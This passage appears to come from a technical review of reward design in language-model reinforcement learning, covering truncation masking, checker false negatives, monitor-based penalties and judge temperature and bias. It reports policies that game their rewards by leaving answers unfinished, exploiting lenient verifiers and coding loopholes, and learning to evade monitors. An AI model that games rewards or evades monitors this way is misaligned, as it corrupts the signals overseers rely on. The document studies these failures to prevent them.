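The policies in the clipping and shaping experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and it is hard to say how size would change the results. A more capable policy may find exploits that a small one never samples, which would make a limit on the reward more useful, but a larger reward model may have fewer flaws to exploit, as the results of Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggest.

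Most of the published comparisons also give one figure per method, with no estimate of how much it would vary across training runs. The difference between running-mean clipping (0.0%) and min-max scaling (67.0%) is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The 3.8-point difference between min-max scaling and the sigmoid could be, since two nearly equivalent settings differed by 6 points on GSM8K.

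The maths experiments compared final answers with known solutions, but the chatbot experiments used DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4 to judge which response was better. If the judge shares a bias with the reward model, a policy that exploits that bias will appear to have improved. Correcting for length removes only the length bias. Only *ODIN* used human raters. Eight students compared policies trained with the repaired reward model to policies trained with a length penalty, but did not rate the effect of clipping.

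The reward models in these experiments had open-ended scales or awarded points at every step, so a limit could remove some of the reward. None of the experiments clipped a score that a judge had written as text. The gains are therefore weak evidence for clipping rubric scores, which rarely fall outside their allowed range.

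## Experiments on what reward to give when an output cannot be scored

Truncated responses are the best-studied outputs that a program cannot score. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and if it hits the length limit first, there is no answer to check. Many training programs treat such a response as wrong. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University argued that this penalty adds noise when the reasoning was sound, as it may have been.

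The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on maths problems with whole-number answers. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, and by default the researchers penalised responses that were cut off at the length limit. When they instead excluded those responses from the training loss, training became more stable and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 30% to 36%.

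They also designed a graded penalty, which they add to the ordinary reward. For a response of $L$ tokens it is

$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le 16{,}384 \\ (16{,}384 - L)/4{,}096 & \text{if } 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & \text{if } L > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1, and one of 20,480 tokens earns 0. A long correct answer therefore never scores below a short wrong one.

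| Training method | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + masking of truncated responses | 36% |
| + a higher upper limit for ratio clipping | 38% |
| + graded length penalty | 41% |
| + averaging the loss over tokens instead of responses | 42% |
| + replacing prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50% |

Each row adds one change to the row above, so the three-point gain for the graded penalty was measured in a run that already had two other changes. The gains might differ if the changes were added in a different order. Each figure averages 32 attempts per problem, but there is only one figure per method, and six points amount to about two of the 30 problems.

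### When masking made truncation more common

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Its experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length, and limited responses to about 8,000 tokens. At the start of a run with the same limit, about 40% of responses reached it. The researchers compared giving truncated responses zero reward with two kinds of masking, which differ in whether those responses still count towards the group's average.

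Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers, two wrong ones and four truncated responses. The advantages would be:

| Treatment of truncated responses | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Masked, but counted as zeros in the average | +1.73 | −0.58 | No update |
| Masked and left out of the average | +1.00 | −1.00 | No update |

In the last row, the advantages of the finished responses add up to zero, so the update does not favour finishing. In the middle row, they add up to +2.31, which pushes the policy towards finishing. A zero reward also pushes the policy away from truncated responses.

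When the researchers left truncated responses out entirely, accuracy among finished responses rose, but truncation became steadily more common and overall training accuracy fell. The report calls this "a form of reward hacking". Masking truncated responses but still counting them in the average gave results between those of leaving them out and giving them zero reward. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, which responses seldom reached, all three policies were equally accurate on AIME 2024. The researchers kept the zero reward, which also made responses shorter.

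The report explains the result by splitting accuracy into two factors. If $c$ is the share of responses that finish and $q$ is the accuracy of those that do, a zero reward for truncation makes the policy maximise

$$c \times q$$

When truncated responses are left out, training maximises only $q$, the fraction of finished responses that are correct. A policy that finishes 90% of its responses and gets half of those right scores 0.45 overall. One that finishes 20% and gets 80% of those right scores only 0.16 overall, but it scores higher on the masked objective (0.8 against 0.5). A policy can therefore gain by leaving responses unfinished, as theory predicts for masking.

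Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found the same problem with PPO. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they excluded truncated responses from the training of both the policy and the value function, the share of responses that were truncated approached 100%. They proved that, with an accurate value function, this update follows the gradient of the average reward among finished responses, as in the Skywork analysis.

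Scoring the truncated responses without masking also went badly, and reward collapsed repeatedly. The best option was to mask them for the policy but keep training the value function on them, which preserves some incentive to finish. Truncation still spiked near step 160 in that run.

*DAPO* describes masking the loss of truncated responses, which would leave them in the group average. If so, it used the milder form of masking, which may partly explain the gain it reported.

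### Whether the length limit decides the matter

A truncated response may be good reasoning that needed more tokens or a loop that would never have ended. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models under different length limits and found that masking truncated responses helped considerably at 8,000 tokens but lost most of its benefit at 20,000. Responses truncated at the higher limit were often repetitive text that showed no sign of ending, for which a zero seems fair. More of those truncated at the lower limit were reasonable attempts.

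This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit the other results. *DAPO* reported a gain at 20,480 tokens, and the Skywork researchers found none at 8,000. The three experiments also differ in their starting models, data and perhaps the form of masking. In *VL Norm* (2025), neither masking nor the graded penalty helped a 3-billion-parameter model learn an arithmetic puzzle. Masking produced the longest responses. The graded penalty produced the shortest, which the paper says limited exploration.

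Developers sometimes give truncated responses zero reward to make responses shorter. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) counted every response longer than 8,192 tokens as incorrect when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Token efficiency improved by 71%, but average accuracy fell by 1.6 points, and accuracy on hard competition problems fell by more.

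Some of the accuracy loss from strict limits may come from GRPO's normalisation. *DLER* (2025) found that tightening the limit from 16,000 to 4,000 tokens raised the average variance of rewards per prompt from 0.29 to 0.40. Normalising advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group helped restore accuracy.

Another option is to make sure the model gives an answer that can be scored. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the program interrupts the model after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens with a phrase telling it that time is up. Replacing these interruptions with a length penalty did not improve performance in a 16,000 GPU-hour comparison.

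### Correct answers that a checker rejects

A finished answer can also receive a zero because the checker does not recognise it. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses that contained a properly boxed answer but were rejected by a common rule-based checker. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and disagreed with one. The checker usually rejected correct answers because of differences in formatting or notation, or because the answers contained ordinary words.

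*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based checkers rejected an average of 14% of correct answers across four maths datasets, and 22% on the hardest one. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are hard to compare.

As a remedy, both teams used a rule-based checker to score each answer and a small language model to recheck those it rejected. The table gives the trained policies' average accuracy over several maths benchmarks, which differ between the two studies.

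| Study and policy | Rule-based checker only | With a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 57.3% |

False negatives thus seem to lower scores by two or three points, but Xu and colleagues' setup makes the loss look larger than it usually is. They trained on questions chosen because the checker had rejected correct answers to them, and one of their four benchmarks consists of questions whose answers are hard to verify. Without that benchmark, the gain shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.2 for the general model and from 2.8 to 1.6 for the maths model. Huang and colleagues used an ordinary training set, so their 2.3 points are probably a better estimate, although they compared the best checkpoint of each run.

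*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker becomes highly important when answers are hard to verify. A checker that compares plain numbers has fewer opportunities for error.

Many of the losses in Xu and colleagues' runs came on problems the policy learned nothing from. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct response to about 50% of problems, while the language models found none for 35%. For the 15% of problems that make up the difference, the checker gave every response a zero even though at least one was correct.

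### Random and systematic rejections

Rejecting correct answers at random does little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added artificial errors to the unit tests that score a policy's programs and recorded the highest true test score each run reached. When the checker accepted 5% of wrong programs, the score was 0.892 if it rejected 5% of correct programs and 0.896 if it rejected half of them. The score fell to 0.781 when the checker also accepted half of the wrong programs. Nearly every setting had only one run, and neighbouring settings differ by up to 0.03 for no obvious reason.

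A checker that rejects too much may be slightly better than one that accepts too much. *Checking the Checkers* compares two results from Rad and colleagues' coding experiments in which the checker's errors left the same gap between good and bad programs. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the checker was clean.

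Real checkers tend to reject the same kinds of answer repeatedly, which can be much worse. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or abstain. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with it refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind, but its overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the loss.

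In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, by contrast, systematic false negatives acted much like random noise. The results may differ because Yue and Vance's models could abstain, which is the best policy on a topic where the judge rejects nearly every answer. A model that must always answer cannot do this, though it can drop a style or format that the checker penalizes.

### When a lenient checker was exploited

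Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned their second-look model. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it then recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its approvals became more reliable. But it was a worse source of reward. After about 450 training steps, the policy began to exploit it. The training reward surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell, and the run collapsed. The run's best checkpoint reached 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% for rules alone.

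The version without fine-tuning produced the 57.3% in the table, and the policy did not exploit it during training. But in separate tests, this version also accepted many deliberately nonsensical answers. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find those flaws, so a stronger policy might have found them. A third model, which gives its verdict directly instead of reasoning first, did well in both settings. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

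A checker's accuracy before training therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work during training. Egashira and colleagues found this in a simpler setting, where a checker that accepted a smaller range of wrong answers led to worse results because its errors all lay on one side of the correct answer. Strict rules were also less risky in these experiments, lowering performance by a few points, while a badly chosen lenient checker ruined the run.

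### Rewarding the format and extracting the answer

An answer in the wrong format often gets zero reward because the scoring program cannot find it. A small open experiment tested how such rules affect what a model learns by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, on 100 school maths problems. The prompt asked the model to put its final answer inside a pair of tags. Accuracy in the table is the share of responses whose last number was correct.

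| Reward | Correct format, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number anywhere in the response | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Weighted sum, 0.3 for format and 0.7 for accuracy | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

When rewarded for format alone, the model always used the tags but almost stopped solving the problems. When rewarded only for the correct number, it nearly stopped using the tags. Combining the two rewards improved both tag use and problem solving, which suggests that penalising bad format is safe only when correct answers earn a much larger reward.

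The experiment then compared three ways of finding the answer in 500 responses, of which 140 were correct. The strict rule read only the text inside the tags, so it recognised 44 of the correct responses, and it accepted two wrong ones. A lenient rule, which accepted any response containing the right number, recognised 135 correct responses but also accepted 57 wrong ones. Taking the last number as the answer was the most accurate rule, with 128 correct responses recognised and five wrong ones accepted.

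The last-number rule was the most faithful, but the model trained with it did worst when the models always chose their likeliest token. It solved 32% of 50 test problems, compared with 46% for the lenient rule, 48% for the strict rule and 46% before training. With random sampling, the strict rule came last at 28%, compared with 34% for the lenient rule and 33% for the last-number rule.

Each figure comes from one training run, and with 50 problems the standard error is about 7 points, so the experiment cannot rank the rules. The strict rule initially rejected 96 of 140 correct responses, but the results give no sign that it was disastrous. The policy can learn to add a missing tag, so these false negatives may become rarer during training.

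### Penalising or removing suspicious responses

Sometimes a program can compute a reward, but there is reason to distrust it. A monitor can flag responses that seem to exploit the reward. The monitor may be a language model or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. The program can then subtract a penalty from a flagged response's reward or remove the response from the update, which is another form of masking.

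*Steering RL Training* compared penalizing flagged responses with removing them from training, using Qwen3-4B on coding problems whose scoring had a deliberate loophole. With no intervention, the trained policy exploited the loophole in 79% of test responses. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced this to about 0% and removal reduced it to 0.9%. Both policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

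The researchers then flipped some of the monitor's labels to reduce its accuracy to 90% or 70%. Penalties still suppressed exploitation better than removal did, but they also harmed the policy's coding ability more, because some honest solutions were penalized. Each setting had three runs.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated the comparison with ten runs per setting and gave a calculation that helps to explain it. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, so an exploit earned 3.5. An honest attempt that succeeded 35% of the time earned 1.55 on average. With a penalty of $P$ and a monitor that is right with probability $a$ on both kinds of response, the expected rewards are

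$$\text{exploit: } 3.5 - Pa \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 1.55 - P(1-a)$$

With a penalty of 3 and 90% accuracy, exploiting earns 0.8 and honest work 1.25. At 70% accuracy, exploiting earns 1.4 and honest work only 0.65. Rearranging the two expressions shows that honest work pays better when

$$P\,(2a - 1) > 1.95$$

A monitor with 70% accuracy would need a penalty of about 4.9, and no penalty would be large enough for a monitor that guesses. The model's success rate also matters. At the 20% success rate seen at the start of training, a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3 would give the two choices the same expected reward. Easier problems should therefore help. Without a monitor, the share of runs in which the model learned to exploit fell from 100% to 60% when the problems were easier.

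If outputs flagged by the monitor are removed, the policy trains on fewer successful exploits, but exploiting still earns more reward than honest attempts unless the monitor catches every case. An exploit that the monitor misses still earns 3.5, while an honest attempt that is kept still averages 1.55. Researchers found the same weakness when they left truncated responses out of the group average.

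Real monitors did worse than this calculation suggests. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat real ones that were at least as accurate before training. The simulated errors were random, so the policy could not learn to cause them. With ordinary penalties from real monitors, most runs still ended in exploitation.

Results on the earlier benchmark were more encouraging. Penalties from a probe with 80% accuracy kept exploitation at 0% in all three runs. That probe had learned from the same kind of coding problems as the policy. In the later study, the main probe learned from other kinds of data, and training lasted twice as long.

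Larger penalties suppressed more exploitation but made the policy more likely to learn to evade the monitor. With the largest penalty, which was scaled to the monitor's score, the policy degenerated in 40% of runs until it gave only incorrect answers. Removal prevented one kind of evasion when the monitor was a probe, though the policy still learned to exploit in some runs. It did not help when the monitor was a language model.

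Results in two other tasks were mixed. In medical question answering, a set of changes that included removal and a more sensitive probe lowered the exploitation rate by 22.4 percentage points and performance by 1.2 points. In biography writing, removal was slightly worse than a penalty. Wong and colleagues recommend removal for probes and more capable models for language-model monitors.

Removing examples of exploitation before supervised training may work better than penalizing exploitation during reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had seen such examples in supervised training. Raising the penalty during reinforcement learning lowered the exploitation rate on a separate coding benchmark from 0.38 to 0.15. When the researchers deleted the examples before supervised training, exploitation stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.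 Deleting the examples requires someone to identify them in advance.

### When the judge's own reply is malformed

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of giving zero reward when a judge's reply cannot be parsed. In the Los Alamos run, Bhattarai and colleagues scored such replies as zero instead of repairing them "optimistically", but they did not test an alternative. They report that zero rewards from the judge became steadily less common during training. The judge may have produced fewer malformed replies, fewer answers may have deserved a zero, or both.

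*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) provides the closest comparison. It trained a model to write code for optimisation problems. A solver runs the code, and a scoring program compares the result with a reference value. If the problem is too large for the solver's licence, the program tries a second solver, HiGHS, and masks the response if that also fails. Failures caused by the policy earn graded scores, so a group in which every response fails can still provide a training signal.

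The researchers compared this design with plain 0-or-1 rewards and with graded scores without masking, and concluded that the results support the full design. However, the full design also masks truncated responses, so the comparison cannot show how much of any benefit came from its treatment of solver failures.

Judging from related experiments, a direct test might find that zero rewards do little harm if malformed replies are rare and random, just as random false negatives did little harm in the coding experiment. If certain topics cause malformed replies, the policy could learn to avoid those topics, much as Yue and Vance's models stopped naming certain capitals.

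Even a low failure rate would affect many updates. If 1% of judge replies fail independently, at least one false zero appears in about 28% of groups of 32, the size used at Los Alamos. If the other responses in a group all receive the same reward, the false zero alone creates the update, as in the earlier example with eight responses. A useful trial would therefore record both which responses cause the judge to fail and how the final policies compare.

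## Experiments on the judge's temperature

Lowering a judge's temperature makes its verdicts more repeatable but hardly changes how often they are right. Li and colleagues ran the largest test of this, using 500 questions, each with two answers to compare. For 350 questions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, people had recorded which answer was better. The other 150 came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and GPT-5.4 supplied the labels. Two open models judged every pair of answers ten times at each of six temperatures from 0.01 to 3.

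The judges either compared the two answers directly, compared them using a reference answer, or rated each one separately from 1 to 10. One prompt asked for only the verdict, and another asked for a short explanation first. Each cell in the table gives the results at temperatures of 0.01, 1 and 3, averaged over the three methods and both sets of questions. Consistency is the share of successive repeats that gave the same verdict. Format errors are replies from which the program could not read a verdict.

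| Judge and prompt | Agreement with labels | Consistency | Format errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, verdict only | 61%, 60%, 57% | 95%, 89%, 74% | 0%, 0%, 9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, with explanation | 59%, 58%, 48% | 90%, 83%, 60% | 11%, 13%, 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B, verdict only | 59%, 58%, 57% | 99%, 94%, 83% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, with explanation | 58%, 57%, 55% | 96%, 88%, 70% | 0%, 0%, 7% |

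When the temperature rose from 0.01 to 1, agreement with the labels fell by less than 2 points in every row and consistency fell by 5 to 8 points. About 40% of verdicts disagreed with the label at both temperatures, so the judges' ordinary errors matter far more than the choice between these settings. The Los Alamos team's temperature of 0.1 falls between the two. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier test of temperatures from 0 to 0.7, in which 0.1 gave the best accuracy and consistency by a small margin.

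In these experiments, the judge sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, so a temperature of 1 added less randomness than it otherwise would. A judge that samples from all tokens might lose more consistency at that temperature.

### Replies that the program could not read

Up to a temperature of 1, format errors depended mostly on the judge and the prompt. When Qwen compared two MMLU-Pro answers directly at a temperature of 0.01, the program could not read 25% of Qwen's replies if the prompt asked for an explanation, but could read all of them if the prompt asked for the verdict alone. Gemma made no format errors with either prompt. On the MT-Bench questions, Qwen's error rate with explanations was 4%.

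Li and colleagues attribute most of these failures to judges not following the instructions for JSON output. The judge's explanation must go in a JSON text field, where a stray quotation mark or a backslash from a mathematical formula can make the whole reply invalid. That may be why exam questions caused more failures than chat, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

The failures also seem to have recurred on the same items. If each of Qwen's replies had failed independently with a probability of 25%, only one of two successive replies would have failed in 37.5% of cases, but consistency in that setting was 95%. Unless the consistency measure ignores failures, the same comparisons must have failed almost every time, and retrying them at the same temperature would rarely have helped. With a default reward of zero, such repeated failures could train the policy to avoid whatever notation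 breaks the judge's JSON.

The explanations may nonetheless have improved Qwen's judgments. Li and colleagues count an unreadable verdict as a disagreement, which gives Qwen 55% agreement with explanations and 58% without in this setting. Among only the readable verdicts, agreement with explanations was 55/75, or about 73%. Some of that difference may arise because the unreadable replies concerned harder cases. Still, a developer who switched to the verdict-only prompt to avoid format errors might get worse judgments.

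A judge can score high on consistency even when it is not working. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller judge, became more consistent as temperature rose, but also made more format errors. Li and colleagues suggest that its verdicts were close to random guesses. Another possible explanation is that a judge whose replies always fail to parse counts as perfectly consistent.

### Noise between similar responses

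A noisy judge can still rank very different responses correctly. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a judge to score sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They had a model rewrite responses to be progressively more or less sycophantic and checked whether the judge's scores followed the intended order. When the judge scored the same response repeatedly, the typical spread of its scores rose from 0.07 points at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between score and intended level stayed near 0.88 at all three temperatures.

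That test was an easy one for a noisy judge. It used 30 responses from three widely separated levels and averaged five scores for each. A reinforcement-learning group contains responses by one policy to one prompt, which are usually much more alike, and often each gets a single score. If true quality has a standard deviation of $s$ and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of $n$, the correlation between one score and true quality is

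$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + n^2}}$$

The correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is 0.95 when noise is 1.01 points and true quality varies by 3 points, but only 0.44 when true quality varies by half a point. Reducing the noise to 0.07 would raise the second correlation to 0.99. A low temperature therefore helps most when the responses are close in quality, provided that the judge's most likely scores still reflect the differences between them.

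In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare closely matched pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate was above 20% for eight of the 29 questions. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two answers, so some of the changes may come from a preference for the first answer rather than from sampling.

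The same judges also scored each answer separately out of 10, and the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Many of the unstable verdicts were thus on pairs in which the judges saw little difference. When a judge has to name a winner, even a negligible difference is recorded as a full win or loss.

Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote made the verdict more consistent, but it took an average of 11 votes to reproduce the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability, and 15 for the least stable questions. Three votes would have been enough if every question had had the same 13.6% rate of dissent. Close questions raise the average because, when a judge favours one answer 60% of the time, a majority of 11 votes matches its usual verdict only about 75% of the time.

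### What varies at temperature zero

Developers do not always know what temperature their judge uses. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute that uses a language model to decide whether another model's answers pass safety tests. The tool's code did not set a temperature, so the model provider applied its default of 1. On borderline items, up to half of the verdicts disagreed over 20 identical runs. The same could happen in a training program that never specifies the judge's temperature.

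Setting the judge's temperature to zero reduced changes of verdict but did not eliminate them. In Tamba's 690 calls to models from two providers, one or two of seven borderline items still switched between pass and fail, even with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Yagubyan also found that verdicts changed less often with greedy decoding, but some still changed.

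The remaining variation comes from the hardware and software that run the model. A computer rounds numbers as it adds them, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which may change with the other requests the server is handling. The effect on a logit is tiny, but if the logits for "pass" and "fail" are almost equal, it can change which one is larger. Greedy decoding then produces the opposite verdict. If the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, a single changed word early on can also change the rest of the explanation.

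*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found the same thing in a test of safety judges that had to choose the safer of two responses. It argues that changes in a judge's choice may not be a fault, since they show that the judge considers the two responses about equally safe. It recommends repeating the judgment and averaging the results, which would show when two responses are nearly tied.

That view is reasonable for a benchmark, but under GRPO a single flipped verdict among equally good responses still produces a full-sized update. Seven borderline items are also too few to show how often this would happen in training. The rate depends on how often the judge is close to evenly split between verdicts, and a policy that improves towards the judge's pass mark may produce many borderline responses.

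Some judge models no longer have a temperature setting. Tamba reports that Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A developer who trains against such a judge can reduce its noise only in other ways, such as averaging several verdicts.

### Biases that stay the same

Lowering the temperature does little to reduce consistent biases, the errors that a policy can learn to exploit. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favor certain positions in a rubric that lists a description for each score from 1 to 5. They gave six judges the same rubric in ten orders, so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time.

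When scoring summaries of news articles, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time. Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first only 12%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each position close to 20% of the time. In all six judges, position preferences were about equally strong at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.

The order of the criteria also affected the scores when a judge scored several criteria in one reply. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points out of 5. For GPT-OSS-20B, the judge in the Los Alamos run, the largest change was about 0.4 points.

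If the program always lists scores and criteria in the same order, part of the judge's order bias affects all responses equally and cancels within a GRPO group. The rest can alter the ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt, once using ten orders and once using the normal order ten times. The two rankings had different top responses for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset.

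Telling judges to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

Judges also contradict themselves for reasons that have little to do with sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen3 judges' preferences were between pairs of answers. On hard questions, the smaller judge's instability score was 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9, and the larger judge's score varied only between 0.405 and 0.415. If random sampling had caused most of the contradictions, a ninefold increase in temperature should have made them more frequent.

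### Differences between judges

Changing the judge can have a much larger effect than changing its temperature. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and then score the answers from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen 2.5 7B's answers an average of 5.99, while Qwen gave them 8.02. Qwen's scores placed it level with the best model, but the five judges together ranked it last.

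The researchers divided the variance of the scores into components. When they averaged one judge's scores over the whole benchmark, that judge's general leniency or severity accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the average, because averaging over many questions had removed most of the noise but not this bias.

A training reward, however, usually comes from a single score, so unexplained variation matters more. The variance due to differences in leniency ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, depending on which model wrote the answers, while the unexplained variance ranged from 0.56 to 1.49. A judge's general leniency also cancels out when the program subtracts the group mean, because one judge scores the whole group.

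The remainder does not cancel out, and most of it is probably not sampling noise, because the MT-Bench judges ran at temperature 0 or the nearest setting the provider allowed. It includes each judge's biases on particular questions and answers, such as higher scores for long explanations in science but not in fiction. These biases can recur in every training step, so a policy could learn to exploit them.

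Zhu and colleagues argue that a higher temperature would increase the noise and leave a judge's average leniency about the same. They did not test this, but it fits the finding that position bias hardly changed with temperature.

The paper's own remedy is to rotate between judges. With five judge calls per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of trials, compared with 20% when five judges took turns. With 50 calls per question, the single judge still disagreed with the full panel about half the time, while the rotating judges did so in only 0.2% of trials.

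Judge rotation would need to be adapted for GRPO, because if a lenient judge scored one response in a group and a severe judge scored the next, the difference in leniency would look like a difference in quality. Using one judge for a whole group and changing judges between prompts would be safer, as would having every judge score every response. Neither method would remove a bias that all the judges share.

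### One greedy score or the mean of several

Greedy scoring is repeatable, but it discards information about the judge's uncertainty. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) compared greedy scoring with sampling five scores and combining them. The judges rated responses from 1 to 5 using a detailed rubric and a reference answer. The table gives the correlation of the resulting scores with human ratings.

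| Judge | Greedy | Majority of five | Median of five | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
| GPT-4o, score only | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.651 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with reasoning | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

The mean did best in every row, and also when the researchers removed the rubric, the reference answer or both. Their explanation is that when a judge's scores are split between 4 and 5, the mean can reflect this with a 4.5, whereas a majority vote or a median is normally one or the other.

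These figures do not show that a single score drawn at random is better than a greedy one, because the greedy method used one call and the others used five. The published consistency figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose $\alpha$ is the agreement among repeated scores, on a scale where 1 means that they are identical, and $r_5$ is the human correlation of the mean of five. If the errors of the repeated scores are independent, the correlation of one sampled score should be about

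$$r_1 \approx r_5\sqrt{\frac{1 + 4\alpha}{5}}$$

For GPT-4o with reasoning, $\alpha$ was 0.908, which gives 0.641 for one sampled score, compared with 0.635 for the greedy score. For Llama, $\alpha$ was 0.806, which gives 0.589 for one sampled score, compared with 0.593 for the greedy score. By this estimate, a single sampled score is about as good as a greedy one, and nearly all of the gain comes from averaging.

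The same reasoning suggests that most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few scores. An average of infinitely many scores would reach about 0.67 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Llama, only slightly more than an average of five.

Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in one of their six judges, Qwen3.5-9B. Its correlation with human ratings of short stories rose from 0.22 at temperature 0 to 0.31 at higher temperatures, although its position bias did not shrink. They always averaged ten scores, but at temperature 0 the ten were nearly identical, so averaging could not recover the finer distinctions. The correlation hardly changed for the other five judges.

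A program can also create variety without raising the temperature. Xu and colleagues kept their judges at temperature 0 and listed the rubric's scores in a different order each time. Repeating the normal order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement that ten different orders gave. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the ten-order improvement and five gave about 85%. Random orders worked as well as carefully balanced ones. Varying the order reduces noise and also position bias, which repeated sampling with a fixed prompt cannot reduce.

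Averaging requires much more computation during training. Taking five verdicts for each response would have raised the Los Alamos run's total from 2,048 to 10,240 verdicts per step. Calculating the mean from the judge's token probabilities takes only one call and is straightforward when the judge writes its score first. When the judge reasons first, the probabilities reflect only the reasoning it wrote, and different reasoning might have led to a different score.

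All these comparisons scored a fixed set of responses, so they cannot show how a policy in training would adapt to the judge.

### Training with different judge formats

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the judge's verdict during policy training in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They used GRPO to train two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions, with eight responses per question. For each rubric criterion, the judge (Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B) either answered true or false or gave a rating from 0 to 10. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the trained policies on four sets of test questions.

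Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons: seven of eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, and three of eight with the weaker one. With the stronger judge, the average gain across all eight comparisons was about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings did better on three of four test sets. The gains are small, and in several comparisons they are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

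The researchers attribute this to ratings producing fewer ties. With true-or-false verdicts, between 26% and 38% of the pairs of responses within a group had the same reward. In 3% to 8% of groups all eight rewards were equal, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the share of uniform groups in seven.

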